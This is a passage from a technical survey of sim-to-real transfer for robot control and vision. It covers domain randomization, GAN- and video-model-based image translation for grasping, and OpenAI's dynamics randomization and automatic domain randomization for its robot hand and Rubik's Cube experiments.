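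Finding the randomized controller is a separate problem. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, proved that gradient descent on a sample of plants reaches the best controller if the plants are similar enough. Even in the most favorable case, their proof allows the matrices of any two plants to differ by only two millionths. They describe this bound as a technical condition of the analysis, so one can infer little from it about where the method stops working in practice.

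Mania, Tu and Recht showed that, for both LQR and LQG, the loss from trusting a fitted model grows only as the square of the error in its parameters, provided the error is small enough for the plant in question. This is consistent with Doyle's result because no single error threshold works for his whole family of examples.

### Optimal control as simulation

In *Reticulating Splines*, Recht (2026) argues that optimal control has always been sim-to-real transfer. An engineer can solve LQR by gradient descent, simulating the plant under the current controller, computing how the cost function depends on each command, and adjusting the commands to reduce it. Arthur Bryson devised the general method, now called backpropagation, in 1962. Reinforcement learning for robots solves the same kind of problem, except that the simulator supplies the equations of motion instead of the engineer. On this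 view, Doyle's controller is a policy trained in a simulator that models the motor slightly wrong.

Nobody knows how accurate a simulator has to be, Recht says, and more detail doesn't always help. He mentions a study of autonomous driving in which a crude model of the car's motion did as well as a more accurate one. Yet two plants that look nearly identical can behave completely differently once a controller closes the loop. Measurement doesn't settle the matter either, because an expensive robot always runs with its low-level controllers switched on. With *u* = *Kx*, the data reveal only the sum *A* + *BK*, and for any matrix *E*

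$$A + BK = (A - EK) + (B + E)K$$

so infinitely many pairs of *A* and *B* fit equally well.

Randomizing the parameters is the popular response to this problem. Recht calls it a variant of dual control, which dates from the 1960s and also minimizes expected cost over unknown parameters. The comparison is fair for the objective, but dual control also includes deliberate test movements to learn the parameters, as in Åström's advice, and a fixed policy without memory can't use what they reveal. Both methods need someone to supply the distribution of the parameters, and Recht asks what the right distribution of friction coefficients would be.

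He observes that in practice, teams deploy the robot, see what breaks, add the missing effect to the simulator and train again. He concedes that this has worked well so far. But it only works if teams can tolerate the failures. Aerospace engineers often can't, and their practice pushed the field toward robust control.

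## Training robot vision on simulated images

Robust control requires a bound on the model's error. Engineers can often give one for a motor or a mass, but nobody has a useful one for a camera image. An image of a tray of objects contains several hundred thousand pixel values, and a different lamp changes nearly all of them without changing where the gripper should close.

Differences between simulated and real images can greatly reduce a robot's success rate. In *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim*, James, Wohlhart and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to pick objects out of a tray using one color camera. It succeeded in 99% of attempts in simulation but only 21% on real arms. A different treatment of the images, with the same simulated physics, raised success on real arms to 70%, which indicates that most of the loss was visual.

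Roboticists developed two ways to address this perception gap. Domain randomization randomly varies the appearance of simulated images so that a network has to learn to ignore it, while domain adaptation makes simulated and real images look alike to the policy.

### Random textures

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to output the coordinates of a particular object, such as a cone or a cube, from one webcam picture of a table. For every training picture, their program chose new random textures for the table, the floor, the background, the robot and all the objects. Each texture was a flat color, a gradient between two colors or a checkerboard. The program also changed the lights, put up to ten other objects on the table as distractors, and added pixel noise. It placed the camera at random within a 10 by 5 by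 10 centimeter box, turned it by up to 0.1 radians and varied its field of view by up to 5%. The resulting images did not look realistic. Because the target's color also changed, the network could recognize it only by shape and size.

On 480 real photographs of eight objects, the average error was about 1.5 centimeters, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in simulation. The team tried six training settings for each experiment and reported the best network, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. That error was still small enough for grasping. Using the two most reliable networks and ordinary motion-planning software, a Fetch robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes. It also picked up a can of Spam in 9 of 10 trials, among groceries that were not in the network's training images.

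Tobin and colleagues then removed parts of the randomization and measured the error on real photographs again, in centimeters:

| Training | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything randomized | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No pixel noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

The last row fits Jakobi's argument that a controller will rely on anything consistent in its simulation, since a network that sees only one object at a time is not trained to ignore other objects. Errors also grew considerably when the program used fewer than 1,000 random combinations of textures and lighting. Training on 10,000 pictures that reused 1,000 combinations worked about as well as training on only 1,000 pictures, so the extra object positions added little.

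A few months earlier, Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, had flown a small drone through real corridors with a network trained only on rendered ones. The network divides the camera image into a grid of 41 by 41 cells and predicts how safe it would be to fly toward each, and the drone heads for the best cell. The network was trained in nine modeled hallways with random wall textures, lights and furniture. In one university building, the drone flew 164 meters with 6 collisions. A simpler network, which predicted only whether the next meter was free, had 13 collisions over about the same distance. In a second building, with narrower halls and glossy walls, the first network had 4 collisions and the simpler one had 7 over about 54 meters. On another flight, the drone crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway behind it, a kind of surface that had never appeared in training.

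Both networks had learned from randomized images, so these flights don't test the randomization itself. Sadeghi and Levine tested it separately, on 620 real images in which a network had to mark the free space. The network trained on randomized images did better than one trained in the same nine hallways with fixed textures and lighting, and better than one trained on a realistic 3D scan of a hallway in one of the test buildings. The network trained on the scan may have done worse partly because it saw only one floor plan.

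Picking unfamiliar objects out of a cluttered tray was harder than finding a known cone on a table. James and colleagues trained grasping policies with mild, medium and heavy randomization of appearance. All three succeeded 98% of the time in simulation, but only 33% to 37% of the time on the robot. Without randomization, the success rate on the robot was lower still, at 21%.

### Features that don't reveal their source

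In *Using Simulation and Domain Adaptation to Improve Efficiency of Deep Robotic Grasping*, Bousmalis, Irpan and colleagues (2017) tried domain adaptation on the same problem. They added 8 million simulated images to 9.4 million real ones, recorded during about a million grasp attempts by six robot arms. Their network takes an image and a proposed motion and predicts whether the grasp will succeed.

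In feature-level adaptation, the images stay as they are and the network's internal features change. A second, smaller network, the domain classifier, reads the features and estimates the probability $\hat d_i$ that image *i* is real. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{domain}} = -\sum_i \big[d_i\log \hat d_i + (1-d_i)\log(1-\hat d_i)\big]$$

where $d_i$ is 1 for a real image and 0 for a simulated one. Training adjusts the classifier to lower this loss and adjusts the layers that produce the features to raise it. The same layers also have to support good grasp predictions, so they can't simply output nothing. If the features carry no trace of where an image came from, and half the images are real, the classifier can do no better than answer 0.5 every time, at a cost of log 2, or about 0.69, per image. The part of the network that predicts grasps then has no means of treating simulated images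 differently from real ones.

Simulated images helped most when real data was scarce. Training on 1% of the real images alone gave 31% success, and mixing in simulated images raised that to 40%. Adding the domain classifier and normalizing simulated and real images separately raised it further, to 59%. Combining the classifier with randomized textures was less reliable, and in three of five comparisons it did worse than randomized textures without the classifier.

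The same experiments tested how realistic the simulated objects need to be. Training on random clumps of rectangular blocks led to successful real grasps 72% to 75% of the time, compared with 69% to 70% for training on 51,300 detailed models of household objects, furniture and vehicles. Each figure comes from 612 grasps, so its standard error is nearly 2 percentage points, but the blocks did better under all four kinds of randomization.

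### Translators that delete the object

Pixel-level adaptation changes the image itself. The usual tool was a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two networks against each other. A translator *G* turns a simulated image *x* into a more realistic one, and a discriminator *D* outputs the probability that an image is a real photograph *y*:

$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1-D(G(x)))]$$

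The translator's loss is low whenever its output looks real, whether or not it shows the same scene as *x*. Changing the scene can even lower the loss. If real trays hold fewer objects than simulated ones, a discriminator can recognize translated images by the number of objects, and the translator can lower its loss by deleting some. The simulator still labels the image with what happened in the original scene, so a network trained on it may learn that closing the gripper on empty air is a successful grasp.

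Rao, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *RL-CycleGAN*, found that a plain GAN deleted some objects, added others and blurred the position of the gripper. A policy trained on its images succeeded in 29% of real grasps, compared with 37% for a policy trained with randomized textures.

Bousmalis and colleagues had already added losses to their translator, GraspGAN, to preserve the contents of the scene. One loss penalizes large differences between the input and output images. GraspGAN must also output a map of which pixels belong to the arm, the tray, the objects and the background, which can be checked against the simulator. Another loss penalizes differences in how the grasp-predicting network responds to the image before and after translation.

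Without using any labels from real grasps, GraspGAN reached 63% success, compared with 24% for plain simulation and 36% for randomized textures. That matched training on 940,000 labeled real images, but GraspGAN's translator had learned from all 9.4 million real images. The robots that took those images had automatically recorded whether each grasp worked, so GraspGAN saved almost no labeling effort and no robot time. Another of the team's results is better evidence that the method reduces the need for real data. With 188,000 real images for training both the translator and the grasp predictor, success was 69%. Real images alone gave 35% at that size, and the complete real dataset, fifty times larger, gave 68%.

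### Checking the translation against the task

GraspGAN's map of arm, tray and objects is specific to grasping. CycleGAN, a translation method from computer vision, imposes a more general constraint by training a second translator *F* that turns realistic images back into simulated ones. After a round trip, the original image should come back:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cycle}} = \mathbb{E}_x\, d\big(F(G(x)),x\big) + \mathbb{E}_y\, d\big(G(F(y)),y\big)$$

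Here *d* measures the difference between two images. If *G* deletes an object, *F* usually can't restore it, so the cycle loss rises. But some harmful changes don't raise the loss. *G* can hide information about the object in a faint pattern that *F* decodes, or the two translators can make changes that cancel out. If *G* moved every object two centimeters to the left and *F* moved them back, the cycle loss would be zero, but the robot's grasps would miss.

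Rao and colleagues closed much of this gap with the policy itself. Their learning algorithm trains a Q-function, a network that takes an image and an action and predicts the total future reward, which in grasping amounts to the chance of success. The robot takes the action with the highest value. A translation that preserves everything relevant to the task should leave these values unchanged, so RL-CycleGAN compares them for the original image, the translated one and the one that has made the round trip:

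$$q_x = Q_{\text{sim}}(x,a),\qquad q'_x = Q_{\text{real}}(G(x),a),\qquad q''_x = Q_{\text{sim}}(F(G(x)),a)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scene}} = (q_x-q'_x)^2 + (q_x-q''_x)^2 + (q'_x-q''_x)^2 + \text{the same terms for a real image } y$$

Suppose an action has a predicted 90% chance of picking up a cup. If the translator erases the cup and the prediction falls to 10%, the first term alone adds 0.64 to the loss. Shifting the cup by two centimeters now raises the loss too, because $Q_{\text{real}}$ also trains on real grasps, in which objects are where they appear to be. The translator can change lighting and color freely as long as the changes don't affect the Q-values. The method can still fail, because the loss is also zero when the Q-functions give every image the same value. Rao and colleagues warn that training may collapse in this way if the losses have the wrong weights.

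When every translator was trained on 580,000 real grasps and the policy only on translated images, the policy succeeded in 70% of attempts with RL-CycleGAN, 63% with GraspGAN and 61% with CycleGAN. The advantage was smaller in *RetinaGAN* (Ho, Rao and colleagues, 2020), which compared the methods on robots that sort trash, where the policy has to pick up a specified cup, can or bottle. RL-CycleGAN reached 69% and CycleGAN 68%. *RetinaGAN* suggests that the gap was small because RL-CycleGAN had trained with a reward for grasping any object. Its Q-values would then not protect the details that distinguish one object from another.

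RetinaGAN instead checks the translation with an object detector, which has to find the same objects in the same places before and after translation, whatever the task. People have to draw boxes around objects in tens of thousands of real images, but only once, and the team used the same detector for grasping, pushing and opening doors. RetinaGAN reached 80% on the sorting task. With 90 grasps per method, its 11-point lead over RL-CycleGAN is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be partly luck.

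### Translating the real camera instead

James and colleagues reached their 70% by translating in the opposite direction. Their method, RCAN, turns real camera images into simulated ones, and is trained without any real images. The simulator renders each scene twice, once with random textures and lighting and once in a fixed "canonical" style, with plain colors for the arm, the tray and the background. The translator learns to turn the random version into the canonical one, and can then process a real photograph as if it were another random version.

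Because the two renderings show the same scene, the correct answer is known for every pixel:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{eq}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_x\,\ell_x(G_x(x_s),x_c)+\lambda_m\,\ell_m(G_m(x_s),m_c)+\lambda_d\,\ell_d(G_d(x_s),d_c)\big]$$

The translator receives the randomized image $x_s$ and outputs an image, a map of object types and a depth map. The three loss terms, weighted by the λs, compare these outputs with the canonical $x_c$, $m_c$ and $d_c$. A discriminator keeps the output image sharp. If the translator deletes an object during training, the loss increases directly, but there is no such check on real photographs.

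RCAN's translated images had small artifacts near the gripper that looked like objects, so the policy often failed to detect that it had missed and rarely reopened the gripper to try again. RCAN also has to translate every image while the robot is working, whereas the GAN methods translate only the training images.

James et al. and Rao et al. used the same kind of arm and the same learning algorithm, so their results fit in one table. "Practice" means grasps the robot makes with its current policy while training continues.

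| Training | Real grasps used | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | none | 21% |
| Randomized simulation | none | 33–37% |
| RCAN | none | 70% |
| RL-CycleGAN, policy sees only translated images | 580,000 | 70% |
| RL-CycleGAN, policy also sees the real grasps | 5,000 | 75% |
| Plain simulation, then practice | 5,000 | 30% |
| Randomized simulation, then practice | 5,000 | 77–85% |
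| RCAN, then practice | 5,000 | 91% |
| RL-CycleGAN, then practice | 15,000 | 94% |
| RCAN, then practice | 28,000 | 94% |
| Real grasps only | 580,000 | 87% |
| Real grasps only, then practice | 608,000 | 96% |

Without real data, RCAN grasped successfully about twice as often as policies trained with randomization. After 5,000 practice grasps, which took about a day, its lead over the best randomized policies was only 6 percentage points. The same practice barely helped the policy trained in plain simulation. The randomized policies had apparently learned features that were useful on the real robot, despite performing poorly there at first. James and colleagues call the randomized policies' improvement surprising and suggest that randomization may be valuable mainly as preparation for fine-tuning. Practice also restored RCAN's ability to notice a missed grasp. Its policy receives the original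 photograph along with the translated one, and may have learned to use the original where the translation was unreliable.

### Video models as renderers

In 2025 and 2026, video generation models replaced GANs in this role. These models learn from large collections of real video, so they have already learned a good deal about how wood, shadows and reflections look before they are trained on robot footage. Several robotics teams use NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer. *Cosmos-Transfer1* (2025) presented the first version, and *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (Ali, Fidler and colleagues, 2025) presented version 2.5.

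The simulator controls the scene through maps that accompany each frame. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026), which describes training data for industrial mobile robots, uses a map of object types (weight 1.0), an outline drawing (0.4) and a blurred copy of the frame (0.1). The generative model fills in the rest and produces one frame for each simulated frame, so the simulator's record of the motion still applies. The model can still make errors when translating the frames. In the *Cosmos-Transfer1* examples, combining several maps preserved the robot's shape better and left fewer artifacts than using a single map.

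In *RoboRender*, Huang, Ai and colleagues (2026) adapted a small open video model, using about 130,000 clips of real robots, to turn simulated runs into training videos for robot policies. The model takes the simulated depth at every pixel, the simulated image of the robot and a written description of the scene. Policies trained only on the generated videos succeeded in 71% of real trials, averaged over eight tasks such as opening a fridge and picking up a radio. This was 7.1 times the rate for policies trained on raw simulated images and 3.6 times the rate for those trained with randomized textures and lighting, which puts those rates at roughly 10% and 20%. Generating several videos from each simulated run, each with a different scene description, raised success by up to 65 percentage points on the opening tasks and up to 10 on pick-and-place.

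RoboRender also adds distractor objects on purpose, much like those of Tobin and colleagues. It blanks out the depth of one region in every camera view and prompts for an object there. The recorded actions remain correct because the robot never needed to touch that region.

Huang and colleagues call this zero-shot transfer. Their policies trained without real images, but the video model used as the translator was trained on 130,000 real clips. GraspGAN's translator was also trained on real data, but its images came from the same arms and the same task. Huang and colleagues used one video model for all eight tasks, and it worked with two robots that were not in its training clips.

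*DemoFoundry* (2026) reports a similar advantage on a single task, putting a can on a tray. In 30 real trials per condition, the policy trained on generated video succeeded 21 times with a green bottle, 22 times against a new background color and 18 times under different lighting. The policy trained with ordinary randomization succeeded 5, 10 and 2 times. The training data had covered all three kinds of change, so the test doesn't show how either policy handles unexpected ones. The generated videos still drift over long sequences, and views from different cameras aren't always consistent.

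Generated images can also be used to test policies. In *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026), an image-translation model redraws the simulator's images while a policy fine-tuned on 402 real demonstrations acts in the simulator. The paper measures success inside the simulator, so a higher score may mean only that the images suit the policy better.

Randomization has done much better than its role as a baseline suggests. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to open doors using only a color camera and measurements of its own joints. They first trained a policy with privileged information, such as the exact position of the handle. A second policy learned to imitate it from rendered images and then improved by trial and error. The renderer gave every surface a randomly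 chosen realistic material, used 5,233 lighting backgrounds and slightly varied the camera. On real doors it had never seen, the robot succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 80% for expert human operators controlling the same robot through a headset and 60% for novices.

Xue and colleagues also compared different amounts of randomization. Without randomization, the success rate was between 5% and 20%, depending on the type of door. It was 66% to 70% with random solid colors and lighting, and 81% to 86% with random textures on everything. These figures can be compared with each other but not with the 83% on real doors. For pulling a door open by its lever, leaving out the random lighting lowered success by 25 percentage points, even with all the textures.

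It's hard to say why randomization gave about 20% in one project and 83% in another, because the tasks, renderers and training methods all differed. Tuning effort is a likely factor. Huang and colleagues note that randomization often needs careful tuning, and a team usually tunes its own method more than the baseline. Their result is good evidence that generated video beats simple randomization, but weaker evidence that it beats randomization as thorough as Xue and colleagues used. The two methods are also easy to combine. The toolchain in *JoyAI-Sim* (2026) randomizes objects and their positions in the simulator, then uses Cosmos-Transfer to make the videos look real.

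### Choosing what the robot sees

A policy can avoid much of the problem by not using color. Depth images and point clouds, which are sets of measured 3D points, don't record surface colors or printed patterns, and Bousmalis and colleagues noted in 2017 that simulated depth differs from real depth much less than simulated color differs from real color. But the policy then loses any information that only color provides. For example, one of RoboRender's tasks is to pick the green marker out of three, which a policy can't do from depth alone. Real depth cameras are also less reliable than simulated ones. RoboRender uses depth inside the simulator, where it is exact, and gives the policy color images.

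Developers can also start with a network that has already learned from real images. In experiments by Tobin and colleagues, a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, located objects fairly well after training on 5,000 simulated images. With enough simulated images, a network that started from random values did nearly as well, although the researchers had expected pretraining to be essential.

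Newer robot policies start from much larger pretrained models. One is π0.5, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions. *ARSTAG* (2026) used simulated demonstrations to train policies for seven real tasks. A fine-tuned π0.5 did best on five of them, with 92.5% success at grasping a brick and 75% at stacking bowls. Diffusion Policy, trained separately for each task, did best on the other two. π0.5's pretraining covered actions as well as vision, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to its results.

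A pretrained model doesn't guarantee transfer. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) describes a policy that was built on a pretrained video model and then trained on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task and no real ones. It succeeded in 14 of 40 real trials (35%). It did better than a Diffusion Policy trained on 10 or 50 real demonstrations per task, but the two had different architectures, and the larger, video-based policy needed 40 high-end processors for about three days.

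Better images also don't change the simulated physics. Rao and colleagues note that RL-CycleGAN, which translates one image at a time, can't correct how objects move. In the ARSTAG project, stacking small blocks and inserting screws remained difficult, and the team lists tight alignment, the gripper's shape and differences between simulation and reality as possible reasons.

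## OpenAI's robot hand, 2018–2019

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers at OpenAI used dynamics randomization, domain randomization applied to properties such as mass, friction and delay, to address errors in the simulated physics. They first trained a robot to push a puck across a table, and later trained a five-fingered robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube.

### Pushing a puck

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a random spot on a table. The reward was 0 when the puck was within 7 centimeters of the target and −1 otherwise, so early in training nearly every attempt got the same score of −1. To learn from these failures, the team relabeled many of them as successful pushes to wherever the puck had stopped.

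The simulator had 95 randomized properties. The mass of each arm link ranged from a quarter to four times its nominal value, the damping of each joint from 0.2 to 20 times, and the mass of the puck from 100 to 400 grams (the real one weighed about 200). Each action lasted 40 milliseconds plus a random extra time, which averaged between 1 and 8 milliseconds depending on the episode. The team did little to calibrate the simulator, and the same commands produced visibly different movements in the real and simulated arms.

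Masses and friction stayed fixed within an episode, so a policy with memory could in principle infer them from how the arm and the puck had responded so far. Peng and colleagues therefore compared ordinary networks, which receive only the current state, with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries a list of numbers from each step to the next and learns what to store in it.

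| Policy | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the robot | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| No LSTM, but sees the last 8 states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, trained without randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomization clearly made the difference between some success and none. The evidence that memory helped is weaker, because the LSTM outperformed either alternative on the robot by only about one and a half standard errors.

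The team also retrained the LSTM policy with some properties held fixed. Fixing the masses of the arm's links lowered the success rate on the real robot to 64%, and fixing the puck's friction lowered it to 48%. Success fell the most when the team fixed the time between actions (to 29%) or left out sensor noise (to 25%). Randomizing the timing by a few milliseconds mattered more than varying the masses over a sixteenfold range, which fits the earlier example of a delayed joint. When the researchers stuck a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which changed its friction and how it touched the table, the LSTM policy still succeeded 91% of the time.

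### Turning a block

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial robot hand shaped roughly like a human one, with 24 joints and 20 motors that pull on tendons. A block lay on its upturned palm, and the policy had to turn the block to within 0.4 radians (23 degrees) of a target orientation. A new target appeared as soon as it succeeded. A trial on the real hand ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 targets in a row.

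The simulator modeled the hand only roughly. It applied torque directly to the joints, whereas the real hand uses tendons, and it treated the soft fingertips as rigid. The hand's touch sensors measure the pressure of fluid in a small balloon, and that pressure also depends on the weather and temperature. The team couldn't simulate the sensors well, so it didn't use them. Instead, the policy received the positions of the five fingertips from a motion-capture system with 16 cameras around the hand. It received the block's position and orientation either from the same system or from a vision network that used images from three ordinary cameras.

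The team randomized the simulator's physics. The block's dimensions varied by 5%, masses by 50% and friction by 30% in either direction. Joint damping varied between 0.3 and 3 times its calibrated value, and gravity changed slightly in strength and direction. The simulation also included effects that the basic simulator lacked, such as backlash in the tendons, markers that the cameras briefly lost, small random pushes on the block, and an 80-millisecond delay that affected each motor with a probability of one half. The team also added noise to the observations, some constant through an episode and some new at every step.

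The policy was again an LSTM. Every 80 milliseconds, it chose one of 11 possible angle changes for each motor. A second network, used only in training to predict future reward, also received the exact joint angles and speeds, which were privileged information because the real hand's joint sensors were too noisy to provide them.

Training ran on 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics processors, which produced about two years of simulated experience per hour. Without randomization, the policy needed about three years of experience, or an hour and a half of real time. With full randomization, it needed about 100 years, or 50 hours of real time, to reach the same performance.

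Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained further policies, leaving out one group at a time, and ran ten trials of each on the real hand:

| Training | Block tracked by | Median targets in a row | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything randomized | motion capture | 13 | 18.8 |
| No observation noise | motion capture | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| No physics randomization | motion capture | 2 | 3.5 |
| No added effects | motion capture | 2 | 3.5 |
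| No randomization at all | motion capture | 0 | 1.1 |
| Everything randomized | cameras | 11.5 | 15.2 |
| No observation noise | cameras | 3.5 | 5.9 |

The team alternated the first five policies on the same robot, so wear on the hand can't explain the differences between them. Noise made little difference with motion capture, which is very precise, but a large difference with the less accurate cameras. Removing the added effects hurt performance as much as removing the physics randomization, so varying the simulator's existing parameters was not enough.

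Even the best policy's results on the real hand varied widely between trials. One trial reached 50 targets and another reached only one. The median in simulation was 50. An octagonal prism was harder than the block, with a median of 5 on the real hand. The hand never managed more than a few rotations in a row with a sphere, perhaps because the team had not randomized how objects roll. Sometimes the edge of an object caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand didn't have.

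Policies without memory reached medians of 3 and 3.5 on the real hand. Without randomization, networks with and without memory had learned the simulated task equally well, so the LSTM was apparently useful because the physics was unknown. But the team tested the policies without memory at a different time from the LSTM, and repairs between experiments often changed the hand. For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues put the 2018 policy back on the robot. Its median fell from 13 to 2, a larger drop than the one from removing its memory.

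### Letting the ranges grow

Since 2018 the team had changed the simulation, extended the rubber on the fingertips, moved cables inside the fingers and replaced parts of the tendon system. A new policy trained with the old randomization ranges did no better than the old policy, with a median of 1. The original median of 13 had depended on months of adjusting the ranges by hand to suit that particular robot.

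Akkaya and colleagues automated the adjustment with an algorithm called automatic domain randomization, or ADR. Every property *i* of the simulator has a range from $\phi_i^L$ to $\phi_i^H$. At the start both ends equal the calibrated value, so there is only one simulator. The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick one property and one end of its range at random, and set the property to exactly that value.
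2. Draw all other properties uniformly from their current ranges.
3. Run the policy, and record how many targets in a row it reaches.
4. Once that end has 240 results, average them, move the end if necessary, and clear the record.

For the upper end, with $\bar p$ as the average, the rule is

$$\phi_i^H \leftarrow \begin{cases}\phi_i^H + 0.02 & \text{if } \bar p \ge 20\\ \phi_i^H - 0.02 & \text{if } \bar p \le 10\\ \phi_i^H & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

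and the lower end moves the opposite way. These edge tests make up half of all episodes, and the other half draw every property from its range. The policy trains on both. For the vision network, the algorithm widens a range when at least 70% of test images meet the accuracy targets and narrows it when at most 30% do.

The numbers φ are unitless. The size of the Rubik's Cube, for example, is its nominal 57 millimeters multiplied by $e^{0.15\lambda}$, where the program draws λ from the range. One step of 0.02 changes the largest cube by 0.3%, or about a sixth of a millimeter. By the end of training, the cubes ranged from 49 to 66 millimeters. Reaching that range requires about 50 steps in each direction and at least 12,000 test episodes for each end.

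ADR is one answer to Recht's question about the right distribution of friction coefficients, because it makes the distribution as wide as the policy can handle. The algorithm doesn't check whether values are plausible, so simulated gravity ended up ranging from 6 to 14 meters per second squared, although Earth's is about 9.8. People still have to choose which properties to vary, and ADR can't vary an effect that the simulator lacks. To cover some of these missing effects, the team disturbed the motors and the object with the output of a small neural network that had new random weights in each episode. In simulated tests, this worked better than an adversary trained to make the policy fail. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that variety helps transfer more than a strong adversary does.

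They first tested ADR on the block. The simulated test used randomization ranges similar to those from 2018, and each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

| Policy | Mean in simulation | Mean on the hand | Median on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy on the 2018 hand | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| 2018 policy on the 2019 hand | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| New policy, 2018 ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| ADR, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
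| ADR, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The third and fourth policies trained for about 14 days each with identical settings apart from the ranges, so they allow a fair comparison. In simulation the policy with the 2018 ranges was slightly ahead, but on the hand the ADR policy reached about five times as many targets. The policy in the last row also had more computing power and much more time, so ADR alone doesn't account for its lead. To compare the ranges themselves, the team used the average logarithm of their widths:

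$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\big(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\big)$$

where *d* is the number of properties. This was 0.393 for the last policy and at most −0.348 for the 2018 ranges, which makes a typical range at least 2.1 times as wide.

Starting with narrow ranges and widening them, as ADR does, also sped up learning. When the team trained new policies from scratch on ranges that ADR had reached, the policies learned more slowly, and the wider the ranges, the slower they learned. Akkaya and colleagues believe that with wide enough ranges, a policy trained from scratch would never succeed often enough to learn. Jakobi's attempts to evolve a controller in a highly variable simulation failed in much the same way.

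OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), claimed that ADR "frees us from having an accurate model of the real world." But the team's own measurements suggest that model accuracy still mattered. On a simplified cube with only two turning faces, a policy trained in the old simulation averaged 4.8 face rotations on the real hand. After engineers recalibrated the simulated hand and corrected how its finger joints move together, a new policy averaged 14.3.

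### The Rubik's Cube

The simulated cube consisted of 26 small blocks that pushed and rubbed against one another, with 66 degrees of freedom. If one face is slightly out of line, the faces next to it lock, so the hand had to be precise as well as strong. The hand turned only the top face, so it flipped the whole cube whenever it needed to turn a different one. A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, chose the sequence of turns.

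Training ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 29,440 processor cores, and produced about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Meanwhile, the team kept changing the simulation, the network and ADR itself.

For the test, the hand started from a solved cube and had to scramble it, following a fixed sequence drawn at random by the World Cube Association's software. Akkaya and colleagues treat this as equivalent to solving a scrambled cube, and it spared them from setting up a scrambled one for each trial. The full sequence took 26 quarter turns and 17 flips, or 43 steps. Half of it took 22 steps, including 15 turns. Dropping the cube or spending 128 seconds on one step ended the trial. Each policy again had ten trials:

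| Policy | How it sensed the turning faces | Mean steps | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 ranges, two weeks | sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months | sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months, widest ranges | sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, months, widest ranges | cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

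The sensors were in a modified Giiker cube, a commercial "smart" cube that transmits its face angles by radio. Cameras tracked the cube's position and orientation in every trial, and motion capture tracked the fingertips, even in the last row. The camera-only tests used an ordinary cube with one corner of each center sticker cut off, because otherwise a single picture can't show how far a face has turned.

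The percentages are very rough. Two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%, and no successes in ten are compatible with a rate as high as 26%. Two of the six trials that counted as half a scramble stopped at exactly 22 steps, and another stopped at 42, one short of the full sequence.

The researchers also interfered with the hand while it worked by putting a rubber glove on it, strapping fingers together, covering it with a blanket, and poking the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. Training had included none of this, but the hand still managed several turns and flips in every condition. The team did not count successes, so it is unknown how much each disturbance reduced performance. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* reported that the hand had solved the cube with the glove on and with fingers bound,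 which Akkaya and colleagues do not claim.

### What the network remembers

The policy network's weights did not change while the hand was working, so any adaptation had to happen in the LSTM's memory. Akkaya and colleagues looked for it in 10,000 simulated trials in which the policy only flipped the cube, 50 times in a row. The first flip took between five and six seconds on average, and later ones took about four. The averages include only trials that reached 50 flips, because losing the harder simulations along the way would have made the policy appear to improve.

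Flips may have become faster only because the cube had settled into a better position. To test this, the team erased the policy's memory after the tenth flip and again after the thirtieth, leaving the cube and the physics unchanged. Flips immediately slowed and then sped up again, which suggests that memory explains part of the early delay. They never became as slow as the first flip, so the starting position explains another part. When the team instead kept the memory and randomly changed the physics, the policy also failed more often than after the erasure, probably because it continued to use movements that suited the old physics.

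Disabling a random joint mid-trial caused a jump in failures, which then declined. The policy never performed quite as well as it did when the joint was disabled from the start, and in that condition it never performed as well as it did with an intact hand.

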